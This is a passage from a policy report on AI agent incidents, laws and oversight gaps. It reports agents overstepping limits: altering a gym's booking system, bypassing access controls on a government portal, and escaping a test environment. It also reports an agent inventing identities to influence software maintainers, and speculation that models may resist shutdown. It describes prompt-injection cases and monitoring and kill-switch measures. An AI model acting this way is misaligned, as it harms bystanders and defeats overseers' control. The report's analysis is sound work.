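Blocking internet access would have prevented the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, but many useful agents need that access. In a study reported in August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access and found that they took actions outside their instructions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent.

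ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* reports that the institute counted 19 such actions by agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence the maintainers of real open-source software. The attempts failed, and the institute found no harm outside the test. No agent escaped its sandbox.

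The 8 per cent figure comes from agents working on cybersecurity tasks after the institute had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity, so it is not an estimate for ordinary products. The study is useful because it separates agents exceeding their access from agents taking actions nobody requested, two problems that the other incidents combine. An agent can stay inside its sandbox, use only the access it has, and still do something that nobody asked for. A network rule that permits internet access cannot block a deceptive message to a software maintainer while allowing a reasonable one. Somebody has to set narrower limits on what the agent may do online, or review its messages before they go out.

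### A place in a gym class

An ordinary user can have the same problem. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the intelligence agency that includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, discussed a case that ABC News reported on 10 August. According to ASD's summary, an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

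The user got what they had asked for, so they had little reason to complain. The person who lost out was a stranger who had not agreed to deal with an AI agent and could not supervise it. ASD advises people to review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when other users may be affected. Here, a request for approval would have helped only if it had mentioned the other customer, rather than just asking "Book the class?"

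The gym's software could also have prevented this. A booking system should reject reservations made too early and stop one customer from removing another. ASD tells organisations with online services to check their software for such weaknesses because agents may find and exploit them quickly.

### When an outsider is in control

In all these cases, the agents went beyond a task that their developers, testers or users had given them. An outsider's attack is different because a person plans the harm and uses the agent to carry it out. If the hostile newsletter in Maria's mailbox makes her assistant send contracts to a stranger, the assistant is doing what the stranger wanted.

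The distinction affects which remedies help. OpenAI's plan to reward models for stopping when a task is impossible should make agents less likely to exceed their task, but it does little to help when a thief gives an agent a task it can easily do. Preventing that depends more on keeping outsiders away from the agent and limiting its permissions. Stopping the agent quickly helps in both situations, if somebody recognises the warning in time. The difference hardly mattered at first to the people at Hugging Face, because an agent that had exceeded its task at OpenAI looked to them like any other attacker.

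## What do laws and official standards require?

Most official documents about AI agents are advisory, and most binding AI laws don't treat agents as a separate category. Six cyber security agencies have advised organisations on how to adopt agents safely, and NIST is working towards standards, but neither effort is binding. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and a California law on the most capable models impose legal duties that can apply to an agent because of its purpose or the model it uses. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some companies to keep a working way to shut down their systems.

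Older laws also apply when an agent is involved. If Maria's AI assistant emails customer records to a stranger, her firm has much the same data protection duties as if she had sent them herself.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it addresses | Does it cover agents? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-agency guidance | Advice | Developers, vendors and operators of agents | Yes, it is about them | Nobody |
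| NIST's work on agents | Voluntary | Anyone who builds or uses agents | Yes | Nobody, though customers and regulators may ask |
| EU AI Act | Law, with different start dates for different duties | Companies that provide or use AI in the EU | Not as a class | National authorities, and the EU's AI Office for large models |
| California's frontier AI law | In force | Developers of the most capable models | Only through the model | The state's attorney general |
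| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | Companies with large revenue from very costly AI systems | Yes, as systems that operate autonomously | The Department of Homeland Security |

### Advice from six agencies

Agencies from five countries, including two from the United States, produced the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. One of the US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced the guidance on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The guidance sorts the risks of agents into five groups.

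- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when someone else takes over its identity. A calendar bot might be able to read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.
- Design and configuration risks come from an insecure setup. In one scenario, a customer support agent checks permissions only when it starts. An attacker who later compromises its scheduling component can keep using the old approval to get into accounts.
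- Behaviour risks include an agent reaching its goal in a way nobody wanted. If its goal is to keep a computer running, it might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks, those from the connections between components, include misleading tool descriptions, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can tell what caused an action. If several agents together approve a wrong payment, each may hold only a fragment of the record.

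The groups overlap, so they work better as a checklist than as a way to count incidents. For example, the customer support agent's failure could also count under privilege, because the agent had too much access.

The agencies' main advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than most vendors' marketing. This advice is also hard to apply, because a seemingly harmless task can require sensitive access. For example, the assistant has to read Maria's mailbox to summarise her newsletters. The agencies also suggest considering other solutions, including dropping a low-value process.

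For the remaining tasks, the agencies recommend giving the agent little access and autonomy at first, and extending both only as evaluations justify it. People should be able to watch and interrupt the agent while it works, approve important decisions, and audit and reverse its actions afterwards. In uncertain situations, the agent should by default stop and refer the matter to a person. The agencies accept approval by several agents for moderately risky actions, but want a person's approval as well for high-stakes ones.

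That last recommendation fits awkwardly with the advice to keep to low-risk tasks, since an organisation that followed the advice would have few high-stakes actions to approve. But the agencies worry that an agent approved for low-risk work might move into riskier activities by itself. They probably also expect many organisations to give agents riskier tasks than recommended.

No agency checks whether anyone follows the guidance, and ignoring it carries no penalty. But if a customer sued a firm for negligence after an accident, a court might ask why the firm had given its agent unrestricted access against the published advice of six government agencies.

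### NIST's request and what followed

NIST began in January 2026 with a request for information that contained the working definition of an agent. The request covered only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It excluded ordinary chatbots and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. NIST asked about three sources of danger: hostile or poisoned data, models with deliberate backdoors, and uncompromised models that cause harm even when nobody is attacking them.

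Some of NIST's questions concern topics on which there is still little evidence. The agency asked how much progress developers have made in undoing an agent's unwanted actions, and how they manage its interactions with non-users, such as the gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list. It also asked whether agents are widely deployed on the open internet, how their traffic could be measured, and which mandatory disclosures might create new weaknesses. For instance, a full public list of an agent's tools and permissions would help attackers as well as customers.

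NIST asked for information about securing AI agent systems, with responses due by 9 March, to inform voluntary guidelines (*CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*). In February, it followed up with an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led technical standards. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expected the initiative to cover security controls, agents' identities and permissions, communication between different vendors' agents, and testing.

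In the most concrete project at that stage, a NIST centre published a concept paper on applying existing identity and access standards to agents, and took comments until 2 April. CAISI also planned listening sessions in April with people from finance, health care and education about what was holding back their use of AI.

CAISI also helped to analyse a red-teaming competition, whose results were published in March. The results could help NIST write a test for agents, but they don't require anyone to run one.

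NIST's documents often gain influence without becoming law. The law firm Pillsbury points out that NIST's frameworks shape what government buyers ask for and what supervisors expect, especially in banking. It advises its clients to take part early, while they can still influence the standards. This is sensible advice for a bank, but it also means that companies with a stake in lenient standards may have much of the influence over them.

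### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, defines AI systems broadly enough to include agents, though it does not single them out. The definition covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs. The Act's most demanding rules apply to systems intended for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the safe operation of critical infrastructure.

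Maria's assistant is not high-risk when it looks up a hotel, but it probably becomes high-risk if her firm starts using it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, a company that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the legal duties of the system's provider (roughly the developer in this report). This is easy to do by accident with a general-purpose agent, because a firm could in principle change the purpose by typing a new instruction into a product it had bought.

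Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. One such misuse is the NCSC's example of a job candidate who hides a command in a CV.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, understand its limits, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. An approval button alone may therefore not be enough, since Anthropic's paid testers rarely rejected dangerous commands. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

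Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including protection against attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It does not name prompt injection, but a hidden line in a CV seems to be such an input. It also sets no acceptable attack success rate. Since no model is known to be immune, "appropriate" can hardly mean that no attack ever succeeds. A provider would probably have to show that the harness limits the damage from successful attacks.

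For most of the listed high-risk uses, providers assess their own compliance. National authorities can investigate and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For large companies, the maximum is the higher of the two.

The original Act applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A firm that buys an agent to rank applicants should therefore not assume that the vendor already has to meet Articles 9, 14 and 15.

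Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the largest general-purpose models to test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply to the model, so they don't determine what a deployer may connect it to. From August 2026, providers must also make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This could help the supplier who receives strange emails from Maria's agent, since most products in the AI Agent Index had no documented practice of telling people this before the duty began.

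### Duties in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

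New York law also requires safety frameworks and system cards, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The law, called the RAISE Act, was due to take effect at the start of 2027.

Both laws address disasters, so they apply to agents only indirectly. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A developer can comply without publishing how often prompt injections succeed against its model, and a company that only deploys an agent has no duties under the law.

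### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), mentions autonomous "agentic" systems.

The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at current US cloud prices. A company that offers such a system to others would have duties if it had earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. This applies even if it did not train the model, so a large agent platform built on another company's model could qualify, though Maria's firm would not.

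The bill would require a covered company to be able to stop the model's computation, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Suspending one account matters because stopping the model would halt every agent that depends on it. The bill would also require the Department of Homeland Security to consider gentler steps, such as slowing a system or switching customers to an earlier version, and whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

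If an incident occurs, the process would go as follows.

1. The company reports it to the department within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
2. If the department decides that a covered incident has happened, it can order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. It must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.
3. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and operating records, and notifies users as far as practicable.
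4. The department verifies this through an audit, an inspection or other evidence.
5. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but has to obey in the meantime. It can also go to a federal appeals court.

Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day.

Four kinds of event count as a covered incident. Unintended conduct counts if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other three count regardless of harm: interfering with a shutdown, hiding something from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that last definition could include the hostile newsletter that makes an assistant search for contracts, and companies might have to report every successful prompt injection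 they noticed. The bill lets the department revise which companies and technologies are covered, but not the definition of an incident, so Congress would do well to narrow that definition first.

In another respect, the definition may be too narrow, because it excludes anything that happens during red-teaming or other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face break-in began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The incident that prompted the bill might therefore fall outside the definition. A lawyer could argue that the exception ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill gives no such definition of "other structured testing", and an unreleased model earns no revenue from customers.

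The bill would also have done little about the main failure in that case, because staff can fail to recognise that they need to use a stop control even when the law requires one.

Semafor raises the more technical objection that capable models may resist being switched off by copying themselves elsewhere, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. A company can cut power to its own servers without the model's cooperation, so the objection is strongest when the model has already copied itself elsewhere. The same problem arises without resistance when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers.

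At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. On 1 December he also outlined a separate bill on testing and disclosure, which he plans to release before the end of the year (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*).

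### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants rules that apply before anything goes wrong. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, a speed limit on AI systems that develop their own successors, and control over the general pace of progress. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases.

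The embedded evaluators may matter most for overseeing agents inside AI laboratories. An evaluator with an employee's access could test the monitors directly, which METR could not do when it reviewed Anthropic's safeguards.

Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. The leading laboratories also signed a White House accord on 29 September. Amodei says the accord advocates similar steps, but VandeHei and Allen describe it as voluntary. Amodei considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

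His proposals apply to the most advanced developers, so they would do little about an invoicing agent that a medium-sized company has built on an enterprise platform and connected to its bank account.

An earlier attempt, a confidential bill written by Anthropic that Politico obtained in October, shows how much depends on the drafting. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reports that the bill would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Safety advocates complained that this threshold would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to revise the bill.

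Amodei's November proposals had not become law by early December, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. A Senate draft from September would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In the House, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping stronger state laws, but Broadband Breakfast found no new bill text.

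Amodei and Lieu both want a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. A single national standard would be simpler for a company that sells agents in every state, but a weak one that overrode state law could leave Californians with less protection than they have now.

### Are binding rules worth their cost?

One argument for binding rules is that many vendors disclose little voluntarily, as the AI Agent Index found. Competition also puts a company at a disadvantage if it alone is cautious. Amodei argues that only a legal mandate can ensure that everyone complies. Agents also affect people who never chose the product, like the gym customer, and these people have no contract that would let them demand safeguards.

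The best-known objection comes from David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's established companies get rules that suit them. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that these costs make no sense for the many small custom models companies now build.

A $5 million audit would burden a small company more than a large one, taking half the revenue of a company that earns $10 million but 1 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $500 million. Whether an audit requirement hurts small companies depends on which companies it covers. The Kill Switch bill's revenue test would exempt small companies, as would any law that covers only the largest developers.

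Sacks doubts that such a limit would keep most companies exempt. In October he warned that Anthropic's draft bill, which counted models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). That is a reasonable criticism of a fixed number, because more companies can afford to cross it as computing gets cheaper. The Kill Switch bill sets its limit in dollars, so if the price of computing halves, a developer can use twice as much before the bill applies. But a dangerous model could then fall outside the law merely because it had become cheaper to train.

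VandeHei and Allen answer Sacks by noting that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that anyone can download and alter. This is a good reason not to equate size with danger, but it makes the cost problem worse because it supports regulating the companies that can least afford it. For agents, lawmakers could instead base duties on what an agent can do, such as making payments or changing medical records, whatever the size of its model. The EU's list of high-risk uses comes closer to this than any of the American thresholds.

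Other large companies agree with Amodei. OpenAI's leaders have also called for shared limits, and Microsoft's head of AI sees "no path forward without regulation". Their agreement does not settle the matter, because they would say this if they were sincerely worried but might also say it to keep out competitors. Amodei had already acknowledged the accusation of regulatory capture in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The motive matters less than whether a particular rule reduces harm and how much it burdens those it covers.

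Some critics think the proposals are too weak. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, longer than the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead over China. He proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei replies that a pause would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Their dispute is about systems much more capable than today's office assistants, and it depends on how long researchers need to make those systems safe and whether China would agree to a deal.

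Even supporters of regulation accept that detailed rules can also go out of date. Lieu said on 1 December that Congress should set broad standards and leave agencies to carry them out, as it did for medical privacy, because specific technical requirements might soon need revision. For example, if a 2024 law had required human approval of every action an agent took, it would have required something that later experiments found people do badly.

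Sacks's alternative is product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that he calls fears about AI "a panic". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also holds companies, not Congress, responsible for safety, according to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*. An advantage of liability for agents is that lawmakers don't have to predict which safeguards will work, since a developer that expects to pay for the harm when its agent leaks contracts has a reason to find out.

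But liability works only when the victim knows about the harm and can trace it, which a concealed injection may prevent. Even with a full record, the model's developer, the maker of a faulty tool and the firm that granted the permissions could each blame the others. The largest disasters might also cost more than a company could pay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that regulation should supplement liability, and that compliance should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise critical of the essay, agrees on both points.

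Europe is about to test part of Sacks's idea. The EU's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Under the revised Product Liability Directive, software counts as a product, and a claimant has to show that it was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain harms, such as injury, damage to property or the loss of private data. Maria might have a case if an agent wiped her family photographs, but her firm could not use these rules to recover the cost of its leaked contracts.

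## Why does oversight lag behind deployment?

Few laws specifically regulate AI agents, so companies mostly decide for themselves how closely to monitor them. Several causes could explain why companies often do too little, and most incidents fit more than one. Researchers have run experiments relevant to some of these causes, but the evidence for others is mainly single cases or argument.

### Many suppliers and nobody checking the whole

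One company trains the model in Maria's assistant, another builds the product around it, others supply the tools, and her firm sets the permissions. The Frontier Model Forum says responsibility for agent security is shared, including by users and the websites that agents visit. The model's developer cannot see which credentials the firm has granted, and the firm cannot retrain the model. Each can reasonably assume that somebody else has checked how the parts behave together. This situation is common, since Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the products in their Index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

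The best experimental evidence that divided work leads to missed checks comes from teams of agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one $500.

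The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 to meet the safety goal. Even a program that made no unnecessary treatments would then cost

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

No program could meet both goals, so the experiment measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

A manager agent divided the team's work among eight coding agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's program, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

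In tests by Srinivasan and colleagues, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams did across all five models. The researchers attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group leave a problem for one another to deal with, as psychologists have studied in human bystanders since the 1960s. They used a language model to check the records of each run for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. After they adjusted for these three behaviours, the gap fell to about 4 points, a drop of roughly 84 per cent. The behaviours were not assigned at random, so this is a statistical association and may not be causal.

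When the manager named one coding agent safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, the team caught 26 percentage points more of the cases than an ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points, and only this combination reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably do so, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

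The gaps were smaller, at 3 to 17 points, on another task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap. All the models came from Anthropic, and a team of identical agents is a poor stand-in for companies with contracts and competing interests. The study shows that dividing a task can leave nobody checking the result even when all the agents have the same goals, but it can't show how much this contributes to weak oversight in real supply chains.

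Divided supply also cannot explain the missed alerts at OpenAI, which had trained the models and was running the tests itself.

### No clear owner inside the company

Responsibility can be just as divided within one company. In *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, Goli (2026), an engineer at the bank Capital One, describes how one team may manage an agent's identity while a risk owner decides what it can do, a platform team enforces those limits, and a security team keeps the records. Goli recommends a named owner for the agent and for each of these jobs.

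Suppose Maria builds an agent to handle suppliers' emails, then moves to another department. The agent keeps running and its credentials keep working. The IT department knows that the agent exists but not what it is supposed to do, and Maria's successor, who does know, doesn't realize that anyone needs to check it.

Goli's article is an opinion piece, so it shows that a practitioner considers this a problem but doesn't show how common it is. The OpenAI case is stronger evidence because the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board that other staff had already seen.

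Naming an owner may not be enough. In the sepsis experiment, Srinivasan and colleagues also tried telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety, and telling agents to report concerns to the manager. Neither instruction reliably closed the gap. The safety lead, by contrast, had both a specific duty and the power to act on it. Companies that announce "security is everyone's responsibility" may get the same poor result as those instructions did, though this is only an analogy.

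The assistant in the gym booking had an obvious owner, its user, so unclear ownership does not explain that case either. The user had little reason to check whether the assistant had harmed another customer.

### Losses that fall on other people

Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction an externality. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent brings its deployer $100,000 and carries a 2 per cent chance of a $10 million loss. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss:

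0.02 × $10 million = $200,000

On average, the agent does twice as much harm as good. But if the deployer would bear only 30 per cent of a loss, and customers and strangers the rest, its own expected loss is only $60,000. It expects a net gain of $40,000, so it deploys the agent. With these figures, the deployer would decide against deploying it only if it had to bear more than half of the loss.

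Now suppose a safeguard that costs $60,000 would cut the chance of the loss from 2 to 0.2 per cent.

| Choice | Total expected loss | Deployer's expected gain if it bears 30% | Deployer's expected gain if it bears everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not deploy | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Deploy without the safeguard | $200,000 | $40,000 | −$100,000 |
| Deploy with the safeguard | $20,000 | $34,000 | $20,000 |

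A deployer that bears 30 per cent of the liability does best without the safeguard. Under full liability, it does best by deploying the agent with the safeguard rather than deploying no agent. The last column, which covers full liability, also shows the total gain or loss to everyone, so the deployer's interest then matches the public's.

Liability deters less when a company cannot pay for all the harm it causes. A deployer with only $1 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss without the safeguard is $20,000. It expects to gain $80,000 by going ahead without the safeguard, even though it is legally liable for all the harm.

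Compulsory insurance for the full $10 million could solve this. Before the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium would be $200,000 without the safeguard and $20,000 with it. The higher premium would make the agent unprofitable, so the deployer would buy the safeguard. This works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard is in place and estimate how much it helps. An insurer that charged everyone the same premium would remove the financial reason to buy the safeguard. Insurers usually base such estimates on past losses, but agents have a short history, and losses from concealed attacks may never be recorded.

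Insurance also can't replace liability. If the law left 70 per cent of the loss with other people, the insurer would cover only the deployer's 30 per cent. The safeguard would then cut the premium from $60,000 to $6,000, and that saving of $54,000 is less than the safeguard costs.

In several incidents, agents harmed people who had no say in their deployment. Besides the incidents involving Hugging Face and the gym customer, Goli describes one involving an OpenAI agent that was researching Australian government spending on medicines. On 18 June 2026, the agent got around access restrictions on a government portal and reached non-public files. Services Australia, a government agency, received no notice until 10 September, twelve weeks later.

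These cases do not show what share of all losses deployers avoid bearing. Costs that fall on others also do not explain why organisations neglect measures that would protect themselves. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving UK organisations exposed, and an organisation that saves money this way may well bear the resulting losses itself. It may underestimate the risk. A deployer that would bear the entire loss, but thinks its probability is 0.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent, calculates an expected loss of only $50,000 and still goes ahead.

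### Tests that go out of date

Test results describe an agent as it was when it was tested. Afterwards, the vendor may change the model, a tool's author may publish an update, or the firm using the agent may connect it to another database. If a thorough test takes six weeks and the vendor replaces the model every eight, results for the current model are available for at most two weeks out of eight.

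Results for an older model may also be a poor guide to its successor. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task. A firm could not have predicted how a team would do on one task from tests of a single agent, or from tests of a team on the other task. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many problems in agent security have no standard benchmark, so even two recent results may not be comparable.

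This is a good explanation for why agents' behavior is poorly understood, but it doesn't explain why safeguards that require little understanding of that behavior are missing. A spending limit, a named owner and a way to cancel credentials remain useful after the vendor changes the model, although somebody should check that they still work.

### Records too long for anyone to read

METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents used the improvised message board at OpenAI and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, to review them all, and the board was only part of the agents' activity.

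People get tired of approval requests and click through them without reading. The Frontier Model Forum considers it impractical to review each output when many agents work in parallel, and warns that some approval steps may create an "illusion of oversight".

However, people don't have to read everything if software can pick out what matters. During the UK AI Security Institute's tests of agents with internet access, a monitor detected unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff didn't need to read the agents' full records to learn of the traffic, and Goli reports that they contained the incident within an hour.

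Long records mainly explain why people miss things that no program was set up to detect, but they don't explain why OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert had already led them to the message board.

### Reporting a flaw that has no patch

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the maker privately. The maker writes a patch, users install it, and the researcher can then publish the details with little danger. This routine works poorly for prompt injection because no patch removes it completely.

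Many AI companies had not adapted their reporting rules by 2025. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks. Of the 14 policies that took a position on prompt injection, 10 accepted reports of it, compared with 3 of 11 for jailbreaks. These samples are too small to show much about the industry. OpenAI excluded some problems because they "cannot be fixed directly", and Google wrote that fully preventing jailbreaks might be infeasible.

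A company has some reason to refuse reports of an attack it cannot fully prevent, since it might have to pay for new wordings of that attack indefinitely. But refusing them also deprives it of information about which attacks work, which it could use to improve its filters or tighten an agent's permissions.

Reports also have to reach everyone the flaw affects. The same attack often works on several companies' models, and a fix may need changes by the model's developer, the tool's author and the deployer. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. It found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, so a researcher has to contact each company separately. Most forms also had no standard field for the model's version or the product it was used through, which developers need to know to fix a flaw.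 Someone reporting a flaw in an agent would also have to describe the harness and its tools.

Longpre and colleagues conclude that flaw reporting for AI is "decades behind" flaw reporting for software. They built a form that can send one report to several developers and public databases, but have not yet measured whether it leads to faster repairs. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would send each report to organisations that subscribe to a relevant label, such as a model's name.

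Better reporting helps only after somebody has found a flaw and is willing to report it, and it would not give Maria's firm a record of what its agent did last night.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Even where a complete patch is possible, people may not have time to write it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to find flaws in widely used software. These are mostly ordinary programming errors rather than weaknesses in agents, but they show how repairs can fall behind when AI makes flaws easy to find and people still do much of the work of fixing them.

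*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a review by the security company VulnCheck. After seven months, Anthropic listed 37,966 possible flaws. Its public ledger contained 5,276 entries, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries. Anthropic had marked 217 of these as fixed and had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

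Anthropic's dashboard (2026) counts more patches, 629 for 5,087 reported flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed". Anthropic's figure is therefore the better measure of repairs, but it still covers only about 12 per cent of the reported flaws, partly because Anthropic sent many of the reports only recently and patches take time.

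The backlog begins before reports reach maintainers. Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. It now sends unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for them, which shifts the reviewing to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had examined 34 of Anthropic's 45 reports by early November. He found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities.

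Checking flaws carefully before reporting them may help. KIberblick, which runs a small AI-assisted search, says it checked each of the 120 flaws it reported and that maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. KIberblick is promoting its own service and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so both have an interest in criticising mass reporting.

AI-written patches may not clear the queue either. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complex vulnerabilities. Both models rarely produced a complete fix without changing the program's other behaviour. Newer models may do better, and six difficult cases are weak evidence of how well models patch simple ones.

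Known software flaws persist partly because too few people are available to repair them. That shortage doesn't explain why companies give agents too much access, since an administrator can often correct this without a patch.

### Is this the usual delay of a young technology?

People generally adopt a useful technology before they learn to run it safely, and the same may be true of agents. Programmers knew about SQL injection by the late 1990s, yet it peaked only around 2010. It became rare once programming tools made the safe method the easy one, even for programmers who weren't security experts. Cloud computing had a similar delay. Amazon launched its main storage service in 2006 but didn't start blocking public access to all new storage areas by default until 2023, after many customers had exposed data by mistake. On this view, agents will become safer as vendors build the lessons of early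 accidents into their products.

There are signs that security and oversight are improving. Piao and colleagues found that seven vendors updated their reporting policies for AI in 2023 and at least twenty did so in 2024. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now has authentication rules, and newer models resist prompt injections better.

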